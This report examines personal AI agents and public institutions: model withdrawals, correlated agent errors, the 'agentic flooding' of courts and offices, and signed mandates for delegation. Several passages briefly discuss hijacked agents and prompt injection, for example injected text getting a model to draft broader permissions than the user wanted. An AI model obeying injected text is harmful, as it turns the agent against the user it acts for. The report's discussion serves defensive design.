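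It is unclear how many people lost a model they were using. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes Anthropic objecting to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the model was three days old, so that figure probably counts everyone who could have tried it. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), running sessions ended with an error, new ones switched to another model, and requests from other companies' software failed. An OpenClaw user who had picked Fable 5 would have had to choose a different model, which is much less trouble than replacing the whole agent.

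Fable 5 came back on different terms. A new safety filter flagged more harmless coding requests and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay for use. It cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026). One benchmark group reported that the model's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, but nobody has verified this result, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.

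Providers also withdraw models for their own reasons. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after many people complained. Keeping a second provider as a backup may not help during an ordinary outage, because one fault can affect several providers at once. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people for several hours.

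### What portability and fallback would cost

An agent that someone has used for two years holds information about her budget, her dentist and how hard she likes to bargain. If she can't take this information with her, only a steep price rise would make switching worthwhile. European data protection law lets people transfer data they have provided to one company to another, but regulators' guidance excludes what the first company has inferred from that data. She could probably transfer her dentist's address, but might not be able to transfer what the agent has inferred about her bargaining style.

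Full portability would need a common format for memories, and the exported file would be a new target because it would hold the complete picture of the user that makes a hijacked agent valuable. An attacker who controls the agent might even request the export. A provider could require a fingerprint and a day's delay, but this would also slow down honest users. Any poisoned memories would move with the file. The new agent would still need fresh permissions for every account, and the user should cancel the old ones. An easier precaution is to keep a plain list, outside the agent, of connected accounts, regular payments and deadlines. The list takes perhaps an hour to write, but it goes out of date.

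Public services can keep fallback channels that work without an agent, such as telephone lines, paper forms and counters. A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates the cost. Suppose 5 million people each rely on an agent for one official task a month, and the service fails for 19 days. About 3.2 million tasks would be affected. If one in ten can't wait and takes a member of staff ten minutes, the extra work comes to about 53,000 hours, or 580 people working seven hours a day for 13 working days. Keeping that many people in reserve at €50,000 a year each would cost €29 million a year, or about €6 per agent user. Training existing staff to step in would be cheaper, but it would take them away from other work.

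### Relying on another country's companies

British customers lost access because of the June order, which Washington issued without their government's involvement, though it did not target any particular country. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the suspension raised the question of technological sovereignty, and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, am.ee reports. A foreign government that can interrupt a service may also be able to demand users' data.

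Using several providers helps only if they answer to different governments. The European Parliament's platform offers models from four companies, three of them American. A state could also run an openly published model on its own servers, where no foreign company can switch it off. The state would have to pay for hardware, engineers and security updates, and the model might be weaker than the best commercial ones. That may not matter much for a fallback, because simple tasks such as renewing a parking permit don't require the best model.

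So far, the danger is easy to exaggerate. The suspension covered two models for under three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available abroad. No government appears to have cut off another country's personal agents to put pressure on it. But the June order shows how quickly a government could cut off access. Anthropic had to comply immediately, and a user with a filing deadline that evening would have had no warning.

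### A million agents with the same flaw

Mistakes, like hijackings, can affect agents independently or all at once. Suppose a million people ask their agents to fill in the same form, and each agent has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 forms will be wrong, with a standard deviation of about 100. If they all come from one shared flaw that has a 1% chance of being present, either every form will be wrong or none will. An office with enough staff to correct 11,000 forms would easily handle the independent errors but could be overwhelmed by the shared flaw.

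Real agents fall somewhere between the two. If *n* agents each err with probability *p*, and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total number of errors is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)). A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from about 100 to about 9,950. A correlation too weak to notice between any two users' agents can therefore account for most of the variation in the total.

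Agents from different providers may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Personal agents' errors should be less alike than errors on test questions, because the agents work with different mailboxes, memories and instructions. A flaw shared by a provider's agents is also easier to correct than many people's separate mistakes, because the provider can fix it everywhere with a single update once somebody finds it.

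### Deposits and appointments

Financial authorities already worry about this sameness, mainly among banks, insurers and traders. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make markets move together, and that financial firms rely on a small number of AI suppliers. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

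The same worry could extend to household savings. A hypothetical bank has a million customers, who each keep €10,000 there and let an agent manage it. If about 1% of them move their money on a given day, independently of each other, the bank loses €100 million, give or take a few million. If all the agents act on the same false report that the bank is failing, they could try to withdraw the full €10 billion. A bank that keeps €2 billion ready could cover the independent withdrawals but not the simultaneous ones.

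People can cause a fast bank run without agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next. Most of that money was above the insured limit, and many depositors were start-ups that shared investors and talked to each other. Ordinary savers have less reason to run, because deposit insurance in the EU covers up to €100,000 per person at each bank. An agent that takes this insurance into account would advise its user to leave the money where it is, and a million agents giving that advice might stop a panic. Daily transfer limits and fingerprint checks would also slow a run. There is no known bank run caused by personal agents, and most users probably don't let an agent move their savings.

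A slower change seems more likely. Banks benefit from customers who never get round to moving their savings to a better rate. If agents do it for them every month, savers earn more and banks lose a cheap, stable source of funding, even without a panic or a mistake by an agent.

Scarce appointments are a simpler case, since agents can get in each other's way even when each does its job properly. Suppose an office releases 1,000 appointments at 8 a.m. and 50,000 agents request the earliest one at once. One succeeds, and the rest immediately try for the next. People who log on later that morning find nothing left. Speed is an advantage even with much simpler software. In Britain, resellers have for years used bots to grab driving-test appointments. The office could remove this advantage by collecting requests all day and drawing lots. But people with urgent needs would then depend on luck unless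 the office set some appointments aside for them, and staff would have to check whose needs were urgent.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could eventually lose their influence over society by depending on AI, even without a coup or a hostile AI. Institutions serve people, they argue, partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI gets better and cheaper, each institution has its own reasons to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind competitors. A strike then no longer stops production, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, as is already the case for some oil-rich governments. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others. For example, companies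 that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, which makes it harder for voters to change course.

Personal agents could contribute to this in a small way. A council may take residents' complaints less seriously if it suspects that software wrote them. But agents could also have the opposite effect, by letting people object to decisions they would otherwise have put up with. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests.

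One objection is that institutions already spend heavily on people they don't need as workers, such as pensioners. Pensioners have votes, legal rights and children who expect to grow old themselves. Norway also remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states where most adults still work and pay taxes, and that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. The objection still has force, because people who stop being economically useful don't automatically lose political power.

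A second objection is that people would notice the decline and use their own agents to resist it. This depends on whether the agents are loyal and people can coordinate. A person may see what is happening and still buy from the cheapest automated company, because her purchase alone won't change the outcome. People could also share in the profits through pension funds or taxes on AI companies, but they would have to secure those arrangements while they still had the power to.

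The argument relies on historical comparison, and no data on personal agents can confirm or refute it yet. Personal agents have a few million regular users and are too new to have changed what a state needs from its citizens. One early sign of such a change would be a public office that stops counting complaints sent by agents because it no longer believes that each one comes from an annoyed voter.

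## How agents increase the load on public services

Many people who could complain, apply or appeal to a public office never do, because it takes effort. As a result, few offices have so far received more complaints than their staff can read. Personal agents can take over much of that effort, and an overloaded office has a practical reason to give each complaint less attention, whoever wrote it.

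### Effort as a way of rationing

Researchers call the effort of dealing with the state "administrative burden". In 2015, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided it into three kinds of cost:

- Learning costs come from finding out that a benefit exists, how it works and whether one qualifies.
- Compliance costs are the forms, supporting documents and deadlines.
- Psychological costs include the stress of waiting and of explaining the same problem to one official after another.

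*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches each of these costs with something agents can do. An agent that reads its user's mail could notice that she qualifies for a rent subsidy, attach her payslips to the form, and ask the office for an update every week without getting discouraged.

Some governments know that these burdens keep people away and leave them in place. Budgets often depend on some people not claiming. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser gave a more defensible reason in 1982, arguing that a tedious procedure can direct help to the people who need it most, because those who need it less won't bother. But people also give up because they work two jobs or read poorly, and they may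 need the money more than people who have the time and equipment to apply.

### A simple model of who applies

Suppose a person applies when *p* × *B* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of success, *B* is the value of the benefit, and *c* is the burden of applying in money, time and annoyance.

In an invented example, one million people qualify for a yearly payment. Each can expect to gain £60 by applying, and their costs of applying are spread evenly from £0 to £120. Only the half whose costs are below £60 apply, so the office receives 500,000 applications a year, and it has enough staff to process 550,000. If agents cut everyone's costs by 90%, the highest cost falls to £12 and all one million people apply. The office then falls another 450,000 applications behind each year. By the end of the first year, a new applicant faces a wait of about ten months.

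A much smaller cut of 9% in the cost of applying would use up the office's spare capacity. If agents reduce the cost by a fraction *r*, the share of people who apply is 0.5/(1 − *r*), up to a maximum of 1, so everyone applies once the cut reaches 50%.

When applying costs less, people also submit weaker claims. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than the cost of applying divided by the value of the benefit. If a £100 benefit costs £60 to claim, the chance must be above 60%. If the cost falls to £6, a chance above 6% is enough. The office then receives more applications and rejects a larger share of them.

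Few people calculate like this, and shame or ignorance can stop them from claiming money they would easily get. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the model still often describes a whole population well. For instance, when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

### Eighty-four possible cases

Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots with web search as agents, so their evidence is mostly about simpler systems than Muse or Dots.

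To find cases, they had a language model list services that might be affected in 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia and Japan, and in 13 fields such as tax, housing and health. This produced 2,288 candidates. Another model searched the web for evidence on nearly all of them, and Schmitz reviewed the results by hand. A case had to meet three conditions: a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who blamed AI for the change. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three.

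Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, people used AI to generate text and then submitted it themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. The largest group, 19 cases, involves courts and legal services.

The researchers warn that none of this proves that AI caused the surges or shows how much it contributed. Only 25 cases include request counts, and in some of those, requests began rising before the release of ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. This is a fair point, but officials read the same news, and an agency with a backlog may find it easier to blame chatbots than its own staffing.

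The method could also miss cases. A clerk will notice an 80-page letter in a chatbot's style, but an online form that an agent has filled in looks like any other.

Schmitz and colleagues also offer a risk matrix of 13 factors for judging how exposed a service is to being flooded with requests. Five concern the likelihood of flooding, such as how much effort an application takes and how much money it can bring. The other eight concern its severity, such as how efficiently the office works, whether the law requires it to answer every request, and how much spare budget it has. They think the near-term risk is highest where a successful request is worth a lot and the effort of applying has kept demand down, as in courts and tax offices. At tax offices, a rule that allows one return per person per year limits the damage. They have not yet tested the matrix against their own cases.

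### Urgent applications at the German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Most claimants pay no court fee, need no lawyer, and owe the other side nothing if they lose, so the main deterrent to suing was the effort it took. In taz's *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen*, Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, says she understands why people upload an official letter to a chatbot and ask what they could sue over. One claimant had asked 25 lawyers for help, and none would take his case.

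The 68 lower social courts received more than 263,500 lawsuits in 2025, up 10%, and almost 40,000 urgent applications, up 47%, according to WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*. Urgent applications ask a judge for a provisional decision within weeks, for instance when someone can't pay the rent. Schmitz and colleagues mention a 55% rise in the caseload of some social courts, which is much closer to the growth in urgent applications than in all cases.

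Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) shows the same difference. New cases rose by 13.4% to 10,850, but urgent applications rose by 53.2%, from 705 to 1,080. The court says much of the evidence points to AI as a major cause, especially in the second half of the year. Many applicants had no lawyer, and their texts were often extremely long and cited judgments that don't exist. But the report also mentions a change unrelated to chatbots. A regional authority changed its practice on assistants for disabled children in nurseries, and most of the resulting disputes were brought as urgent applications.

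In Hesse's social courts, new cases rose from 17,067 in 2024 to 20,330 in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 46% higher than a year earlier. The number of judges' posts stayed at 82. In *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the Hessisches Landessozialgericht attributes the increase mainly to a weak economy and the rising cost of living, and expects welfare reforms to add more cases. It cites AI mostly as a reason each case takes more work.

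Despite the surge, Hesse's courts received fewer cases in 2025 than in any year from 2016 to 2020, according to the report. Cases peaked at 27,879 in 2018, which is still above the early 2026 pace of about 24,600 a year. However, a hospital's dispute over a bill and a 100-page application from someone without a lawyer each count as one case, so the workload may be heavier even though the totals are lower.

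The rise has since accelerated in Lower Saxony. Its courts received 3,083 urgent applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,495 a year earlier, and lawsuits rose by 21%. In Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026), Lioba Huss, vice-president of the state's higher social court, blames AI for most of the increase and says it often advises people to go to court.

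Judges have to deal with urgent applications first, so people with ordinary lawsuits wait longer. So far the delay is hard to see in the annual figures. The average lawsuit in Hesse took 20.7 months in 2025, up from 20, while in Duisburg the average fell from 14.8 months to 13.65.

Nobody knows how many of these filings a chatbot wrote. People rarely label them, so judges estimate from experience, as Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) acknowledges. AI is a likely cause of much of the rise at the social courts, given its timing and its concentration among people without lawyers, and the economy alone would not explain why claimants started citing invented judgments. For Germany's other courts, the federal government said it had no concrete evidence of a current increase in AI-written filings, according to a reply published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

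### Information requests and a go-kart track in Australia

Australia's federal government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, which let anyone ask to see official documents. It cited a wave of AI-generated requests. Opposition and independent politicians attacked the plan as undemocratic. Schmitz and colleagues classify the wave as a rise in the number of requests rather than their length. They list the fees among the responses that appear effective, but elsewhere say only that the government has considered them, so the case doesn't show that fees work.

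A planning dispute in Sydney shows how large a surge in submissions can be. After a go-kart track's lease came under threat, its operators appealed for support on social media. The council received 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track and many written with AI, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The previous record for a development application was 800.

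The operators said the submissions contained 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged about 94 words each, and one person reading 250 words a minute would finish them all in 23 hours. Forty-five days is plausible only if staff also have to register, sort and summarise each submission. In this kind of surge, the fixed work on each item matters more than its length, so a page limit would not help.

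### A council tax appeal for 12p

English homes are placed in council tax bands based on their value in 1991, and owners who think their band is too high can challenge it. Few people check, because they would have to find out what similar houses nearby were worth then. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* asking an OpenClaw agent whether his band was fair. The agent told him that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested what to do next.

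Loosemore stopped the agent at that point. He believes it would have compared floor areas in the public register of energy certificates, measured the neighbours' extensions on official maps, downloaded old house prices, and written and submitted an appeal. This would have taken him one click and cost about 12p. If a lower band saved him a hypothetical £200 a year, a 0.06% chance of success would be enough to justify spending the 12p. However, the valuation office can also raise a band after a challenge, and an agent working quickly might not mention that risk.

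His experiment shows how easy an appeal could become, but he never filed one. The British examples in the dataset involve text that people submit themselves. They include Money Claims Online, where people sue over unpaid debts, and consultations on councils' local plans. Both are receiving more submissions, and more complicated ones. Loosemore also reports that benefit appeals have risen by over 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared. That figure alone is weak evidence of AI's effect, because appeals also rise when officials reject more claims or more people apply.

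### How far agents get without help

Schmitz and colleagues found no clear evidence that agents were already navigating government websites and filing requests on their own. This could change quickly, since agents can already use browsers. Agents could also have started doing this unnoticed, because their requests would look normal.

Agents still face obstacles on government websites, such as complicated logins, pages that depend heavily on scripts, and in-person appointments. RADAR, a benchmark by Luke Jordan, Tiago Peixoto and Manuel Ramos-Maqueda, measures these obstacles in 166 countries. According to The Living Library's *RADAR*, the benchmark tests models with questions about real public services and sends agents to try to use them. It scores whether the agent can find the service, whether the information is specific to the country and traceable to an official source, and whether the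 agent can get far enough to file a request.

Several governments that do well in standard rankings of digital services do worse on RADAR, and many others do better. A website that is pleasant for people may therefore be hard for agents to use. A low score may not protect a ministry from a flood of requests, because an agent that can't find the official rules may rely on an outdated forum post and send a request that is both wrong and long. Jordan and colleagues want governments to make their official information easy for AI systems to read and act on. Starting with information would reduce mistakes, and each office could still decide separately whether agents may file requests.

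### Honest claims, fraud and sabotage

An office that sees only the total number of requests can't tell whether it is reaching people it used to miss or is under attack. Many of the new requests are probably honest, and some are justified. According to Medienservice Sachsen, 24.4% of the 905 urgent applications from insured people and benefit recipients that judges in Saxony decided in 2025 were at least partly successful. The year before, the figure was 26.1%. In Hesse, it was 16% in 2025, excluding cases that were settled or in which the authority gave way. Hesse's justice minister, Christian Heinz, calls the success rate of AI-generated applications "extremely low". He may be right, but courts can't measure that rate without knowing which applications AI wrote.

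Fuchsloch thinks the most important problem may be that chatbots give people false expectations about claims that are honest but hopeless. If a chatbot finds grounds for a lawsuit and the judge rejects the suit, the claimant gets angry with the court and asks the chatbot what to do next.

An applicant who commits fraud knows the claim is false. In Brazil, people have tried to get temporary disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Because such a certificate looks genuine, reading the application faster doesn't help, and the office has to check with the doctor who supposedly signed it.

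Someone can sabotage a public office by overloading it with requests or challenges, even if none of them succeed. A few of the 84 cases are organised campaigns that sent masses of information requests or challenges to voter registrations. In some US states, residents can challenge each other's right to be on the electoral roll, and officials must then investigate. Suppose a group compares the roll with a list of people who have moved and files 10,000 challenges, many of them wrong because two people share a name. If each check takes 15 minutes, staff need 2,500 hours to complete them, perhaps in the weeks before an election (these numbers are invented). If staff rush, they may remove eligible voters who find out only at the polling station.

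*When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organisation TNO, warns that attackers could also use AI voices to flood emergency lines with fake calls. It presents this as a possibility, not something that has happened. A limit on requests per verified person would not stop the 10,000 hijacked agents from the earlier example, because each could file a request in its own user's name.

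### What governments have tried

Governments responded explicitly to the surge in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures such as guidance on using AI. The table compares four broader approaches and, where Schmitz and colleagues give a number, shows how many of the 84 cases included each one.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the state | Who may lose out | Where tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, limits and other hurdles | Fast, unless the law must change | Low | People with little money, time or digital skill | 14 cases, e.g. blocked internet addresses in Japan |
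| Lower benefits or narrower eligibility | Needs legislation | Saves money | Recipients, including those who never used AI | US welfare reforms in the 1990s, before AI |
| Redesigned or automatic services | Often years | High at first | People whom official records miss | 13 cases, all small, e.g. a check of case numbers in South Korea |
| AI in processing | Faster for single steps than for whole decisions | Software, checks and reliance on a supplier | People with unusual cases, if the software misjudges them | 21 cases, e.g. detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil |

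A fee might reduce the load on the German social courts, where suing costs nothing. The presidents of the states' higher social courts have asked for €15 per urgent application. Saxony proposed the fee to the other states in November 2026, with support from Hesse, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026). The justice ministers could not agree, because the fee might also deter justified applications. taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden* reports that a working group is to make proposals by February. The Bundestag would then have to pass a law, so even a simple fee could take a long time to introduce.

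In the application model, a small fee would deter few people who expect to gain much. Agents have reduced everyone's costs to £12 or less, so a £15 fee would bring the highest total cost to £27. That is still below the expected gain of £60, so all one million people would apply. The office would have to charge £53.40 to get back to 550,000 applications. A €15 fee would work better against claims with little chance of success, since a 3% chance of €300 is worth only €9. But the claimant has to know that her chance is 3%, and a chatbot may have told her that her case is strong. The fee would also prevent someone with a good case but no money from applying, unless the law exempted her. VdK, a German welfare association, opposes the fee for this reason and wants more staff and better technology for the courts, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026).

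Other hurdles are easier to target. Bindra reports in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* that Holger Lange of VdK would rather limit court filings to a few pages, as the European Court of Human Rights does. This would exclude few people, because a chatbot can shorten a text as easily as it can pad one, but the limit wouldn't reduce the number of filings. After a surge of objections to property valuations, the Netherlands changed its rules so that firms acting for owners could no longer collect fees on certain types of request. Owners can still object themselves, so the reform may lose some of its effect if their AI agents start doing what the firms did.

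In Britain, authorities can already refuse information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that lawmakers did not have machine-generated requests in mind when they wrote these rules. Under the official guidance, authorities consider a request's burden, motive and value when deciding whether it is vexatious. This seems sensible, because using a chatbot to write a request doesn't make it less valuable.

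Lowering benefits protects the budget but does not reduce the office's workload. In the example, expected payments double from £30 million to £60 million when everyone applies. Parliament could bring them back to £30 million by halving the benefit. Each person could then expect £30, which is still more than the £12 cost of the most expensive application, so the office would receive as many applications as before the cut. People who used to claim without an agent would get half as much.

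Redesigning how people file claims can reduce the work for courts and agencies. The German judges' association NRV (2026) proposes assisted online filing for lawsuits and urgent applications. The website could ask for the disputed decision, its date and what the person urgently needs, which would give the judge facts that 80 pages of generated legal argument often leave out. For some benefits, the state could pay everyone who qualifies without requiring an application. Agents would then have no applications to submit, but the budget would have to cover everyone who is eligible. This wouldn't work for disputes, because people who think the authority is wrong still have to say so.

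Only 28% of OECD countries have a standard way to measure the burdens their services impose, according to the OECD's *Building human centred and proactive government services in the digital age*, so few governments know where to start. Schmitz and colleagues recommend linking the most exposed services to digital identity, so that an office can limit requests per person and fill in information it already holds.

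Public offices can also use AI to keep up. Baden-Württemberg is developing an assistant to structure and summarise long filings, and some of the state's social courts will test it next year. By law, a human must still make the judgment. A judge who relies on a summary could miss a good argument in a long filing, but if she reads the whole filing to be safe, the tool saves little time. Letting a model read submissions from the public also creates a risk of prompt injection.

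RadicalxChange, which campaigns for public participation, recommends that consultations use software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters with the same message then count as one view from one group. This would have kept the go-kart campaign from winning by volume alone. A court can't use this method, because 10,000 people with the same complaint about their rent subsidy each have a right to a decision.

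None of these measures works equally well against honest, fraudulent and hostile requests. A fee mainly stops honest people with little money, while a well-funded campaign can pay it. Checking certificates catches fraud but doesn't reduce the time staff need to read an honest 80-page letter. A limit on voter challenges per person would make sabotage harder and inconvenience hardly anyone, because few voters have a good reason to challenge hundreds of others.

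### Whether governments can cope

Schmitz and colleagues don't think flooding is a severe operational risk to governments, because the strain so far is moderate and past surges, such as mass comment campaigns, became manageable once governments added hurdles. They worry that governments will add hurdles again, since better options take too long to set up once a surge has begun. Offices would keep running, but the people whom agents could have helped would be shut out again.

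Loosemore is more alarmed, writing in Computer Weekly that governments are "not remotely ready" for the demand agents will cause, though he thinks it may take a couple of years to arrive. He thinks adding friction would start an arms race between governments and citizens that both would lose. He wants governments to clarify and perhaps tighten their rules instead, though he regrets that this would remove grey areas that now let officials be flexible. His firm advises organisations on digital services, so it may benefit if governments share his worry.

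The two sides disagree more about whether hurdles will keep working than about what is happening. The evidence favours Schmitz and colleagues for now. Hesse's social courts had 26,254 open cases at the end of 2025, compared with 36,108 at the end of 2019, and they got through that earlier backlog while staying open. But the earlier surges that Schmitz and colleagues rely on, like nearly all of their 84 cases, involved people who still had to do the rest of the work themselves. An agent that can fill in the form, pay the fee and answer the follow-up questions would weaken most hurdles except those that require the person to appear in person. Even without such agents, urgent applications in Lower Saxony doubled within a year, which is faster than a state can usually train judges.

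Both views support the cheapest of Schmitz and colleagues' recommendations, checking each service's exposure now. An office could start by working out how many people qualify, how many apply, and how long its staff would need if all of those eligible applied. In the example with one million people, this calculation would have shown that the office would be unable to process 450,000 applications, before any agent filed a claim.

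## Proving who an agent acts for and deciding whether to admit it

An office may know how many requests it can handle but not who is sending them. Suppose a city's parking office receives a request to renew a resident's permit, sent from her account after a login with the right password. Like the internet company with the disputed bill, the office can't tell whether the request came from her, her agent or someone who has hijacked the agent.

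### Why passwords and CAPTCHAs don't settle it

A correct password shows only that the sender has access to the password. An agent that logs in with a resident's password gets every power her account has, so besides renewing her permit, it can change her address or pay an old fine she meant to contest. The office can't see any limits she typed into the agent's chat. She has to change the password to be sure the agent no longer has access.

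CAPTCHAs, such as puzzles where visitors pick out traffic lights, are meant to separate people from software. A capable agent may solve them or ask its user to. Even a perfect CAPTCHA wouldn't show whom a visitor acts for, so it would block an account holder's own agent and admit a human thief with a stolen password.

Websites also rely on software to identify itself accurately. A program normally sends its name with each page request, but any programmer can change that name. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid, but it works only if they follow it.

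### Renewing a parking permit with a mandate

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a counterparty to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without her airline password. OpenID Connect lets her sign in to one site with an account from another company, such as Google, which acts as the identity provider.

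Suppose the permit costs $60 and the resident is willing to pay up to $70. The renewal would then go as follows:

1. She proves her identity to the identity provider, which issues a signed statement about her, called an ID token.
2. She registers her agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token with a unique identifier, and perhaps a description of what it can and cannot do.
3. She signs a mandate, a verifiable record of what the agent may do, within which limits and until when. This one allows it to renew the permit for one number plate, pay the parking office up to $70, and act until Friday. It refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can reuse it for another person or agent.
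4. The agent presents the mandate to the parking office.
5. The office checks the signatures and the expiry date, asks the provider whether the tokens are still valid, and compares the request with the limits.
6. If she changes her mind, she revokes the mandate, and the office's next check fails.

The last step helps only if the office checks at the moment of the transaction. If it updates its records only overnight, it may accept a mandate she revoked that morning.

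Most people won't write the limits in step 3 as computer code. South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn an instruction such as "renew my permit for no more than $70" into precise rules, which the user then reviews. They recommend that these rules mainly limit what the agent can reach, for instance by letting it open the permit page but not the page for fines. Ordinary software can enforce such a limit even if someone has tricked the agent. The translation can still go wrong, for example if the user has two cars and the model picks the wrong plate.

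A spending limit can fail if the agent sends the same request twice within a second. The office may check both requests before it has counted either payment, and she pays $120 for two permits. The protocol proposed in *Provable Authority* (2026) avoids this by setting the money aside before it issues a permission that works only once.

The agent also has to check the office, since a fake parking site could accept a genuine mandate and keep the $60. When two agents deal with each other, South and colleagues want each to check the other. In their example, a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent. Without these checks, an impostor could pose as the hospital.

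### The competing designs

No single standard covers all of this. The table compares five designs by what the parking office would learn from each.

| Design | What the office learns | What is missing for the permit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | User, agent and limits | Support from the office and an identity provider | Research proposal |
| Agent identifiers (Chan and co-authors) | Which agent it is and who answers for it | The user's limits | Research proposal |
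| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | What purchase the user authorised | Proof that she lives in the parking zone | Published protocol |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Whether the agent is a recognised one | Proof that she lives in the parking zone | Published protocol |
| EU digital identity wallet | Who the user is | The agent and its limits | National rollouts |

Google's protocol ties the user's signature to the exact contents of the purchase with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the details, so an agent couldn't take the user's approval for a $60 permit and attach it to a $600 one. *Provable Authority* notes that the protocol also returns receipts. Another protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how an agent checks out at a shop.

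It is hard to tell how much anyone uses these systems. Google announced its protocol in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations, but a company can support a protocol before any of its customers use it to pay. Muse and Dots can still sign in to websites with the user's saved password, which needs no cooperation from the site.

EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A resident could use it in step 1 to prove that she is the person in the city's records, whereas an email account proves only that she controls that address. This matters most when an office limits requests per person, because anyone can open ten email accounts. For a parking permit, an email address may be enough if the office already has her details.

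### What a valid mandate cannot show

A mandate shows what an agent may do, but not why it is doing it. Suppose the resident's mandate allows "one parking permit, up to $70" without naming a license plate. An attacker who hijacks the agent can renew the permit for his own plate, and the request will pass every check. Naming the plate prevents this theft, but a mandate that narrow also stops the agent from dealing with anything unexpected, such as a replacement car the resident registered last week.

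The attack can also come before the user signs. South and colleagues warn that injected text could get a language model to draft broader permissions than the user wanted. If she signs them, the office receives a genuine mandate for actions she never intended to authorize.

A signature also doesn't prove that she understood what she signed. In Yan's experiment, even participants who had set their own rules approved most of the overreach they were asked about. A mandate for "vehicle services up to $70" is easy to approve on a phone and might also cover a fine. The office could ask her to confirm a plain description, such as "renew permit for this plate, $60", but then the agent has to wait for her. She may reasonably prefer a broad mandate with a low spending limit, which caps her loss without requiring her to foresee every step.

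### Proof without a complete trail

If the resident uses one identity provider for everything, the provider can learn whenever her agent deals with the parking office, a clinic or a benefits agency. Someone could infer a lot about her from a list of these dealings, even without seeing their contents. South and colleagues warn that this makes the provider a potential single point of surveillance. A similar list for the defence official could help a spy who wanted the official's travel plans.

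One remedy is to give each counterparty a different identifier for the same user. The parking office and the clinic then can't match their records by comparing identifiers, but the provider may still know that both identifiers belong to her.

Verifiable credentials are signed statements that she stores herself and presents when needed. Some let her reveal one fact without the rest. For the permit, her agent could show that she lives in zone 4 without giving her date of birth. The issuer doesn't have to take part each time she uses a credential, so it doesn't automatically learn where she has used it. South and colleagues acknowledge that such systems need more work on functions that OpenID Connect already handles well, such as revocation. If the office doesn't contact the issuer, it needs another way to find out that a credential is no longer valid. The issuer could publish a list of cancelled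 credentials, or issue credentials that expire within days.

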